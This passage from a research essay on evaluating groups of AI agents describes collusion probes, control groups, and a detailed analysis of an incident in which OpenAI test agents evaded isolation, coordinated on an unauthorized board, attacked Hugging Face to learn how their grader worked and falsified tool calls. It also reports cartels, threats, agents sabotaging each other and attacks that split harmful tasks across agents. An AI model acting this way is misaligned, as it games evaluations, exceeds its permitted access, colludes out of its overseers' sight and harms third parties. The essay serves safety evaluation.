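| The same probe, with the instruction and private messages removed from the context | 0.61 |
| Trained on agents that freely chose whether to collude, with the same text removed | 0.73 |

The perfect score in the second row came mostly from an extra note in the refusers' prompts saying that they had declined. The last row is better evidence that activations contain something about the decision itself. But before the vote, that type of probe caught only 45% of collusion attempts, with false alarms in 1% of honest episodes.

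An evaluator should also score the agents before the outcome is known. After the committee had voted, a rule that only checked for votes for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990, but before the vote it detected nothing.

In another test, Mohsin and Rahman trained the collusive goal into some agents' weights and removed all mention of it from the prompts. Probes distinguished these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. The probes could not have been detecting an instruction in the prompt, but they might have detected some trace of the training other than the collusive goal.

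Even a probe that detects a decision to deceive doesn't show that agents are working together. In an early version of the benchmark, the probe flagged a lone "colluder" with no partners every time. To identify a coalition, Mohsin and Rahman compare the average score of each possible set of suspects, *C*, with the average of everyone else:

*S*(*C*) = (average of *C* − average of the others) / √(1/|*C*| + 1/|others|)

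where |*C*| is the number of suspects. If five agents score 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0, the two high scorers together give 3/√(1/2 + 1/3) = 3.29, more than any other set. If all five score 3, every possible set gives zero. Like coalition advantage, this statistic misses a group in which everyone colludes, so the evaluator should also report the highest individual score.

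## Combining the measures and deciding what to test

After taking these measurements, an evaluator has results on several scales and has to decide what to test. If the evaluator rescales each result from 0 to 1 and takes the average, two groups with the same average may still need completely different tests.

| Group (invented scores) | Coordination | Common goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and engineering agents that keep reversing each other's decisions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
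| Isolated copies with the same assignment | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The danger in the first group is that the conflict escalates. The copies in the second group exchange nothing, so the evaluator can learn most of what matters by testing one copy, then check what happens when many run at once.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a real group of the first kind. Three agents running the same Claude model were each told to rewrite one program in a different programming language. Nobody told them about each other. Over four hours they disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that found and killed each other's processes. Each agent's actions depended heavily on the others', so this group would score high on most measures of coordination.

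Weighting the average doesn't help, because the weights determine how much coordination can make up for the lack of a common goal, and there is no reason the same weights should suit every test.

### A profile of results

The evaluator should instead report the results side by side. Five entries cover most decisions:

- how far coordination exceeds that of the same agents without communication
- how much better one goal predicts the group's choices than several goals do
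- whether that advantage persists in other settings
- any sign of defection or of a coalition, and who belongs to it
- which agents follow the nominal objective

Each entry needs a margin of uncertainty, and an unmeasured entry should be marked "not measured", never zero. Similar activations and matching private answers can support an entry, but they shouldn't count separately, since copies of one model produce both even if they never interact.

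The table gives the tests that each pattern supports.

| Pattern | Capability test | Propensity test |
|---|---|---|
| Strong coordination, one goal that persists across settings | Whole system | Whole system, plus any agent that departs from the goal |
| Strong coordination, opposed goals | Whole system, including damage from the conflict | Each component, alone and facing its rivals |
| A subgroup coordinates at the others' expense | Whole system and the subgroup | The subgroup, with the outsiders tested separately |
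| Weak coordination, same goal or habits | One copy, then many at once | One copy, then many at once |
| Weak coordination, different goals | Components, then the whole system wherever their work meets | Components |
| Unclear results, or failed controls | Whole system, subgroups and components | Rates at every level, with no tendency attributed to the whole |

Testing "many at once" is necessary even when the copies ignore each other, because a habit that is at most a nuisance in one agent can be a serious problem when many share it. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed jobs on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They all sent requests up to 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs.

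### Capability tests without a unified agent

Testing the capabilities of the whole system is worthwhile even if the group is nothing like a single agent, because loosely connected parts can do harm together. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), an adversary split harmful tasks between two models. A capable model that refused harmful requests did the difficult but harmless part, and a weaker model that was less likely to refuse did the easy but harmful part. The pair succeeded far more often than either model alone, although the models had no common goal and no contact except through the adversary.

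Attackers have since used the same idea with agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude for espionage. One Claude agent divided the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, and other Claude agents carried them out. Anthropic's monitoring missed these subtasks. Anderson also cites Makins and colleagues, who found that monitoring each agent's record separately fails against this kind of attack.

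How the developer organizes the agents affects what a capability test finds. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Within the core directories, the two methods found about as many flaws per token, so the experiment is weak evidence that communication made the agents more efficient. But only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. An evaluator who tried just one of these arrangements would have missed many flaws the model can find.

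### When a tendency belongs to the whole

An evaluator can always report how often a group did something, such as switching off the alarm in 18 of 40 runs, however divided the group was. Saying that the group *tends* to switch off alarms is a prediction about other settings, and it may fail if the result depended on how someone happened to divide the work.

To attribute a tendency to the whole system, an evaluator therefore needs evidence of a persistent common goal. A one-goal model should predict the system's behavior better than rival models even when the evaluator changes the task, the wording of the prompts or the agent that speaks first, or replaces a member with a fresh copy. If the one-goal model predicts better only under certain conditions, such as a tight deadline, the evaluator should include those conditions in the description of the tendency.

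### Teams that put business before ethics

A group can behave quite differently from its members. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

In ten of the twelve tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal for a client. Each task was based on a US federal enforcement action, so the tempting but harmful plan resembled something regulators had accused a real company of doing. Managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and a communication director wrote the proposal. The single agent received the same list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among those roles before writing.

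In the other two tasks, software teams built systems. One system recommended news articles, and false articles tended to get more views. The other selected which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times. Seven language models graded the proposals for business value and for adherence to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave. The researchers scored the software by running it.

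With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics. The difference was very large when a bank asked how to earn more from its loans. Shen and colleagues report in a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target poor customers, while the team proposed finding them by zip code.

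Refusals explain only about a fifth of the gap in ethics scores. Single agents refused more often, and each refusal earned a perfect score, but removing every refusal narrowed the gap across the consultancy tasks from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale.

The transcripts point to more than one cause. In one run of the news task, one agent wrote documentation that promised to minimize misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked likely misinformation first. False articles made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% for the single agent. The team's members were working at cross purposes and nobody noticed, so it would be odd to say that the team wanted to spread misinformation. In the consultancy, agents that raised ethical concerns had their emails ignored, and the others then stopped writing to them, which looks more like a coalition. The whole-system test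 was worth running in both cases, but the news team needs someone to check that its parts fit together, and the consultancy needs a way for objections to reach the final proposal.

The gap also depends on the model. The table gives the team's ethics score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |
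| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |

With the newer model, the gap nearly disappeared in two settings and didn't change in the third. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with GPT-4.1, whose single agents also scored low on ethics. GPT-5-mini's teams often couldn't format their emails correctly. An earlier version of the study was titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, and the change from "are" to "can be" is justified. All these models date from 2025, so the study is more useful as a reason to test newer teams than as a prediction of how they will behave.

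#### More chances to cheat

Groups may also find more unintended ways to solve a task. *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), an unsigned digest of Anthropic's findings, reports that on a web-research test, the model reached answers by unintended routes in 0.24% of single-agent runs and 0.87% of multi-agent runs. The digest attributes the increase to agents sharing strategies, but having more agents could produce a similar increase without any sharing. If four agents search independently and each has a 0.24% chance of finding an unintended route, at least one will find one 0.96% of the time (1 − 0.9976⁴). Only a comparison with agents that don't communicate would show whether sharing mattered.

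#### Facts that never reach the group

A group can also have the facts it needs and still choose wrongly. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups running other Claude models. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. Testing the members individually would therefore have greatly overestimated how well most of these groups perform.

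### Current practice

System cards, the documents in which AI developers publish safety results for a new model, still contain little about groups of agents. Anderson complained in August 2026 that they included only two kinds of multi-agent test, a set of basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5 and Vending Bench Arena, in which models compete at running a business. Developers had done slightly more than this. *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post about an earlier card, describes a multi-agent search test in which Opus directed other Claude models.

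Vending Bench Arena has at least exposed some tendencies. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in the arena after Anthropic trained it to resist adversarial agents. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, when Anthropic left out the training that had caused it.

Anthropic describes Opus 5 in its card as the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behaviour. Shen and colleagues' findings are a good reason not to assume that this result for the model also holds for a team.

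The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered group behaviour by accident. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), agents running Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real people and organizations during a routine cyber evaluation. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It also left accounts and instructions, which later agents found and used.

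AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on October 1, lists three changes AISI made before resuming most of its work: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during evaluations, and a review of evaluation design. The first two should make it easier to keep agents apart or to notice when they meet, but deliberately testing how a group behaves is a separate task.

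### Calibrating the measures

Before relying on a profile, an evaluator should check the measures on groups whose structure is known. These control groups should use the same model, tools and task as the group under test, because a threshold that suits one model may be wrong for another.

1. **Run the agents without communication.** This is the negative control, and its coordination scores may still be high. In an early version of one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of the code exactly the same name.
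2. **Divide one agent into parts.** For a positive control, a single agent that sees everything acts through several accounts, one for each role. The logs resemble those of a group, although one decision-maker chose every action. If the goal test doesn't favour a single goal here, it is unlikely to work on a real group.
3. **Plant conflicts of known strength.** The evaluator can give opposing instructions to one agent, then two, then four, or can increase the weight that each agent puts on its own objective. A useful measure of conflict should rise with the dose. The weakest conflict that it detects reliably is the limit of its sensitivity.
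4. **Fix the thresholds, then test the real group.** Choosing thresholds after seeing the group's results makes it too easy to confirm a suspicion.

Closing the message channels may not be enough for the negative control. In an Anthropic experiment, agents setting prices for competing sellers began to collude almost as soon as they had a private channel. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. The evaluator has to close such indirect routes too, or record them as communication.

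Evaluators also need to check planted conflicts, because agents sometimes agree to end them. In the programming-language experiment, the agents agreed on a truce in 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In some of the Mythos runs, an agent locked the others out and then reversed its decision. A low overall conflict score may be correct for these runs, so the evaluator should score each hour separately and confirm in the logs when the agents were working against each other.

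Shen and colleagues offer some evidence that graded controls can work. They built 90 versions of the consultancy, instructing anywhere from none to all of the agents to ignore ethics. A larger share of agents without this instruction raised the ethics score and lowered the business score.

### An eight-agent example

Suppose eight agents maintain the software of an online pharmacy: a planner, four coders, a tester, a reviewer and a security agent. The evaluator wants to know whether they could copy patient records to an outside server, and whether they tend to switch off a security check that delays a release. The numbers in this example are invented.

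The evaluator first sets three thresholds. They are illustrative, and nobody has established standard values.

- Coordination counts if it exceeds 95% of the scores from runs without communication.
- One goal counts as the better explanation in a given setting if the whole 95% interval for its advantage lies above 0.1 bits per choice.
- A tendency belongs to a group without qualification only if one goal is the better explanation in all three settings tested.

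The controls mostly give the expected results. One goal has an advantage of 0.50 bits for the divided agent and 0.01 bits for the agents without communication. The conflict measure flags all 20 control groups in which four agents have opposing instructions and 15 of 20 with two such agents, but only 6 of 20 with one, so it will usually miss a single dissenter.

**Capability.** The evaluator puts dummy patient records on a test server and asks for them to be copied. Each arrangement gets 40 runs.

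| Arrangement | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight agents | 14 of 40 | 35% | 22% to 50% |
| All eight, no communication | 1 of 40 | 2.5% | 0.4% to 13% |
| One agent, same tokens and permissions | 3 of 40 | 7.5% | 3% to 20% |

The group's interval lies above both of the others, so the capability result applies to the eight agents and their channels as a whole, regardless of how the goal test turns out.

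**Propensity.** In ordinary work under a deadline, the check ends up switched off in 18 of 40 runs. This happens in 17 of 40 runs in a different codebase with a deadline, and in 2 of 40 without a deadline. Coordination among the eight agents passes the threshold in every setting.

Judging from the messages, the planner, the reviewer and one of the coders seem to be responsible. With 246 possible coalitions, this pattern could arise by chance, so the evaluator uses 20 extra runs to pick out the suspects and tests them only on the other runs. To estimate the uncertainty, the evaluator draws 40 whole runs at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the advantage. The evaluator does this a thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

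| Setting | One-goal advantage, all eight (bits) | One-goal advantage, the trio (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.25) | 0.40 (0.22 to 0.58) |
| Deadline, different codebase | 0.02 (−0.17 to 0.21) | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.55) |
| No deadline | 0.04 (−0.16 to 0.24) | 0.03 (−0.18 to 0.24) |

A single goal never explains the eight agents' choices better than several goals do. For the trio, a single goal is the better explanation in both settings with a deadline. That advantage disappears when the evaluator closes the channels, so a common assignment isn't the explanation. The trio doesn't meet the threshold for claiming a tendency without qualification, but the evidence supports the narrower claim that these three agents work together to remove the check when a deadline is near.

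The evaluator then tests each of the other five agents alone in 40 runs, and none of them switches off the check. This result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% for each agent, since an agent with that rate would have a 5% chance of never switching off the check in 40 runs (0.928⁴⁰ = 0.05).

The evaluator decides to report the copying of records as a capability of the whole system, to study the trio as one unit in further propensity tests with deadlines, and to keep testing the other five separately. The evaluator makes no claim about what the whole group wants. If the trio's interval had run from −0.1 to 0.9, the table's last row would apply and the evaluator would need more runs, about four times as many to halve the interval's width.

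### What could make the results wrong

#### Agents that suspect a test

Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a significant increase over earlier models in how often the model mentions being evaluated. In a group, one agent that suspects a test can tell the others. An evaluator should search the messages and reasoning text for such remarks and compare the runs with and without them. Deleting the runs that contain them would bias the result, because the agents that recognize a test may also be the most capable.

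Suspecting that a scenario isn't real doesn't always make an agent behave better. Help Net Security describes an incident in which Mythos 5 correctly worked out that it was attacking a real organization's systems, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and carried on. AISI was unsure how far the agent in its own incident believed its scenario was fictional. A high rate of harm in a test may therefore overestimate how much harm the agents would do if they knew the consequences were real.

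#### Runs that affect each other

The intervals in the example assume independent runs, but the agents in AISI's evaluation left things behind for later agents. Agents can do this without intending to communicate. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a set of notes on the web-research test, reports that some commercial sites turned agents' search queries into permanent web pages, which later agents could find.

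If *N* runs come in batches of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same batch, they are worth only about

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 40 runs in batches of ten and a correlation of 0.2, that is 40/2.8, or about 14. The evaluator should reset every account and server between runs, and check whether the harmful behaviour becomes more common in later ones.

#### Sensitivity to prompts

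Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes failed attempts to test whether a simulated company of agents would drift from the truth. Some early prompts told agents to read carefully and revise stale explanations, and some roles mentioned integrity, so the test mostly measured whether the agents followed instructions. Giving every agent the same memo also spoiled several attempts, because the company then behaved like a group of people editing one note.

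A prompt's wording doesn't always matter. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, it made little difference whether the prompt assigned roles, appointed a chief executive or just told the agents to form teams. An evaluator can't know in advance whether the wording will matter, so it's best to write several versions of each prompt and report the range of results.

#### Model judges

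Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the consultancy proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the model judges gave them 0.85 and 0.42. Both groups rated single agents higher, but relative to the spread in ratings, the gap was half as large for people as for the judges (0.87 standard deviations against 1.74). Only one person rated each proposal, so the study could not measure how much people agreed with each other.

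The judges also tended to let ethics influence their business scores. To keep the two apart, the researchers added a separate ethics question to the business form and ignored the answers. Evaluators can avoid the problem altogether when a program can check the outcome, as in the software tasks.

#### Changes after the test

A result applies to the group tested, and developers often change their groups. In the game-building experiment, Anthropic varied the number of agents from 10 to 80. As groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 grew, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the finished program fell steeply. Groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this drop mostly by having each agent keep to its own files. Agents running Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Upgrading the model could therefore change how much the agents depend on each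 other, even if every prompt and channel stayed the same.

The evaluator should say in advance which changes require a new test. These should always include a new model, a new channel, wider permissions and a large increase in the number of agents. If the pharmacy replaces its reviewer, the trio is no longer the one the evaluator studied, and the old propensity result gives little evidence of whether the new reviewer will join the other two.

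## Applying the measures to OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An evaluator of a real incident like this has only a single run and whatever records survive, whereas the pharmacy's evaluator could set thresholds, run controls and repeat every test 40 times. The main outside account of the attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. OpenAI gave them access to the agents' messages and reasoning text.

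OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into practice software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to complete through the specified flaw. Some agents with impossible tasks noticed that they could leave each other messages on a server they all used to install software, and one of them started the main message board on the evening of July 8. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

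The agents soon worked out their flags by other means. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how they got the flags, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version had no such check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

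### Which agents belong to the group

The share of agents that joined the attack depends on where the evaluator draws the boundary.

| Group | Agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All the agents that OpenAI launched | Tens of thousands | At most about 3.5% |
| Agents that used the board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

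The first two percentages are divisions, and the first takes "tens of thousands" to mean at least 20,000. The third comes from Wijk and colleagues, who counted even agents that took part only briefly. That figure shows how readily established users of the board took up a new project, but is weak evidence of what a copy of the model would do on its own. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's address, so agents that never found the board are largely missing.

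For a capability result, the widest boundary the logs support includes the 1,200 agents, the board, and the outside accounts and servers they used. The agents also passed some files through other services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorized messages sent through the software server.

### Coordination beyond shared habits

An agent that called itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted the bracketed part of the name) became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on July 9 to around 5% on July 11, as other coordinators took over. These figures are rough because they combine two ways of recognizing an assignment.

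Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with this coordinator. The 95% interval for the share of all agents is about 17% to 48%, or roughly 200 to 575 of the 1,200. Some agents may not have done the work they received, so the coordinator's actual influence may have been smaller. Its reach was wide for an agent that nobody had appointed, but most agents probably never received work from it.

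Something like a replacement test happened by accident at about 01:30 on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped running at once, probably because some outside process ended them. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped, and activity against Hugging Face dropped significantly. But losing the coordinators may not explain the drop, because many ordinary agents stopped too and the agents had learned little about the grader from the attack.

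The agents' mailboxes include examples of agents influencing each other and of copies of one model behaving alike. On July 9, one agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. Later, an agent inspected another agent's mailbox seven minutes after it appeared, reasoned that this was a useful new convention, and made its own. Isolated copies could have produced the first two mailboxes, but the last agent's reasoning shows that it was copying another. The agent that founded the board seems to have confused the two processes, because it thought that many others had discovered messaging at the same time when its own messages had inspired them.

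Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent probably could not have reached alone, although nobody has tested this. Learning about the grader does require more than one agent, because grading begins after an agent has finished, so only other agents can use what its run reveals.

In other work, the group may only have been faster than a single agent. The newsletter Understanding AI reports an estimate by Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, of how much agents running GPT-5.6 Sol slow each other down. In the usual form of the economic model he uses, *N* agents work *N*ˣ times as fast as one, and Ord puts *x* between 0.5 and 0.7. If that held here, 1,200 agents would have worked about 35 to 140 times as fast as one, while using 1,200 times as much computing power.

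### One goal or many similar ones

Over 90% of the 533 agents joined the same attack, which could reflect a common predicament rather than a common goal. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The board's users were therefore mostly copies of one model with the same kind of problem.

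An agent could also think of Hugging Face without this board. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent in a training run in May that could not find a file its task required. The agent searched Hugging Face and tried to get the file with a user's exposed access token.

Wijk and colleagues studied motives by having AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The labelers could assign several motives to each of the 100.

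| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the practice software | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

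The researchers didn't have time to inspect these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, nearly all the agents sought the same thing, but each may have sought it to improve its own score. A general way to fool the grader would help every agent that was stuck, so a model that assumes one shared goal and a model that assumes hundreds of separate goals would both predict that the agents would join.

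The two models make different predictions about who will do the work. A selfish agent would let others search for a solution and then use it. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice such free-riding. Agents posted discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks and often took up open jobs without much thought about whether they would benefit. They rarely made explicit trades, in which one agent offered help in return for the same help. This is some evidence that the agents cared about the group's success, but it is based on impressions rather than measured rates.

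There were also exceptions. One agent considered keeping a method off the board until it had finished using it. Another proposed risky experiments to learn about the grader, and other agents carried them out. The agent that proposed them prepared one too, but deleted it minutes before submitting its work because it thought the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit.

### What the sacrifices cost

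Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, and several crashed or ended their runs while sharing information with the others. This looks like strong evidence of a common goal, though its strength depends on what each agent thought it was giving up.

Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of passing its task if it refuses to run an experiment and *q* if it agrees, and the experiment should produce *B* extra passes among the other agents. If the agent values another agent's pass at a fraction *w* of its own, it will agree when

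*wB* > *p* − *q*

If the experiment would raise the chance of passing by 1 percentage point for each of 300 other agents, then *B* = 3. An agent that gives up a 50% chance of passing must have a *w* above 0.17. An agent that gives up a 2% chance needs a *w* of only about 0.007, so its agreement is very weak evidence of concern for others.

Many of the volunteers had little to lose. The coordinator told recruiters to look for agents near the end of their budgets. Other volunteers were what the agents called "poisoned", meaning they had seen their flag in a way they thought would disqualify them. One recruiter pressed a reluctant agent by saying that it was already poisoned and had no score to lose, while the result could save hundreds of others. Another agent still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its chance. After others urged it on, it concluded: "Our own utility maybe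 already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

These agents were wrong about the grader and could have passed by submitting the flags they had, so they actually gave up a very good chance of passing. But an evaluator who wants to infer their goals has to use the chances of passing they believed they had, ideally taken from reasoning recorded before anyone asked them to volunteer.

Obedience is another possible explanation. One volunteer reasoned that it should obey the collective, and Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions. An agent that follows orders may agree to a sacrifice even if its *w* is zero.

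The best evidence of concern for others comes from agents that still expected to pass. One reasoned that if its submission succeeded, it would not need information about the grader, but it set up the experiment for the shared pool anyway. Nobody has counted how many agents did this, or how many in the same position refused.

### Holds, vetoes and a refusal

The agents developed rules for working together. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal or STOP to end an activity. Some resources also had an owner. Wijk and colleagues classified 3,810 messages as coordination of this general kind, about 5% of the non-file messages they could categorize. This count doesn't measure how often agents followed the rules.

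The agents sometimes followed the rules carefully. When a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond, a teammate hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate.

At other times the rules failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes of a riskier proposal, then went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's processes were blocking a queue and that the agent had ignored requests to pause. OpenAI describes the swarm as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

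These agents disagreed about methods and about shared resources while pursuing much the same result. Disagreement about the attack itself seems to have been rarer. One agent recognized malicious activity and decided not to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds, but kept using stolen access. A third asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another agent successfully vetoed the idea as social engineering. The agent that cast the veto had earlier found credentials that helped start the attack, so it can hardly be counted as opposing the attack itself.

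The researchers searched all the transcripts for attempts to alert humans. They found that three to six agents considered doing so, but none tried.

Up to 53 of the 533 established users did not join the attack. Some may have refused, while others may have been busy or stopped running. Until we know why they did not join, the refusal rate could be anywhere from a fraction of 1% to nearly 10%. Regret and coalition advantage do not help here, because no formula gives the value of the choices each agent passed up.

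### How reliable the records are

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, agreed on seven questions with the researchers, and could redact non-public information. The researchers' second draft relied on about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. The researchers then traced 100 random messages and found the likely sender of 99 in the final set of about 1,300 transcripts. Because many transcripts have gaps or end early, they estimate that this set contains a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

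Agents had also falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. The researchers found only small, obvious tests, but they could have missed subtler cases. An evaluator should therefore check important actions against server logs that the agents could not edit.

A less obvious weakness of the analysis is that the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and agents running that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The researchers warn that the model may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were. That would affect the motive labels and the counts of assignments, which are the main evidence for unity. People or a model from another developer could relabel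 a random sample to estimate the error.

### Training in groups

OpenAI's agents had some practice at working together. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has said that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to exchange messages and encourages them to achieve objectives together. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that it trained the research model to advance persistence and multi-agent collaboration.

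OpenAI believes unauthorized communication began when agents generalized from this training to situations where they were supposed to work alone. Using its monitors, OpenAI found that severe cases became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model's training also overlapped with the use of an earlier unintended message board, so the agents may have learned that such boards were worth looking for.

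Each agent may therefore have been inclined to cooperate before it met any others. If so, the tendency to join is a property of the model, and an evaluator could measure it by testing one agent, even though the attack took hundreds of agents. Changing the training would then be a more lasting remedy than closing one message board.

#### The wiki posts

A separate set of messages suggests that the tendency extended beyond ExploitGym. Collusion.wiki reports about 18,000 posts on public websites by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, mostly on a little-used German programming wiki. Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 agent edits there. The agents were working on timed web-research tasks and weren't supposed to be able to write to the internet. Many had to answer questions that others had already answered, so they asked for answers and pooled their results.

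Most of the activity took place in the week from June 16, when agents made about 13,000 edits. According to the software developer Simon Willison, they noticed on June 19 that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backups with names starting with ZZZ. The researchers believe these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face. Volunteers have since traced likely agent posts to at least 14 sites, but Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) notes that most of these finds are small and many have not been independently confirmed.

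The wiki posts show agents cooperating on a different task and through a different channel, which makes it less likely that the July board was a fluke of one test. They are weaker evidence of a common goal, because an agent gives up very little by sharing an answer. The researchers also have no reasoning text to examine, and the agents chose their own names, so the number of agents is uncertain even though 3,700 or more names appear in the posts.

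### Records and experiments that would decide the question

For now, an evaluator can attribute the capability to the agents and their channels as a whole, but the evidence about their tendencies falls in the decision table's row for unclear results. The most important missing evidence is a comparison group of agents that could not communicate with each other.

OpenAI may already have records that would help fill this gap in the evidence. It could count how many agents that had impossible tasks but never found the board went looking for outside systems to break into. If many did, the agents' shared model and tasks would explain much of their apparent unity. OpenAI could also read the transcripts of the established board users that didn't join the attack to see how many refused.

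Other questions need new experiments, using dummy servers in place of real companies' servers. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model, so the company would have to restore it or use a similar one.

1. **Give each agent a private copy of the board.** This would supply the comparison without communication that the July records lack.
2. **Show a single agent a scripted board.** If it joined an attack as readily as the July agents did, the tendency to join would not require a real group.
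3. **Assure some agents that they have already passed.** An agent that cares only about its own score would have no reason to keep taking risks for the others.
4. **Vary the cost of volunteering.** Some agents should have a good chance of passing and others almost none. The requests should also vary between orders and neutral descriptions of what the others need, to separate obedience from concern for the group.
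5. **Remove only the coordinators.** If other agents took over their work and continued toward the same end, the goal would not depend on a few leaders.

The third and fourth experiments best test whether the agents shared a goal. If agents that had already passed kept working for the rest, and agents with a good chance of passing gave it up without being ordered to, a single shared goal would predict their choices better than hundreds of separate ones. The evaluator would still have to repeat the experiments with other tasks before treating the group as one unit. If the agents stopped helping as soon as their own scores were safe, they would be better described as many similar agents that cooperated because they were all stuck.
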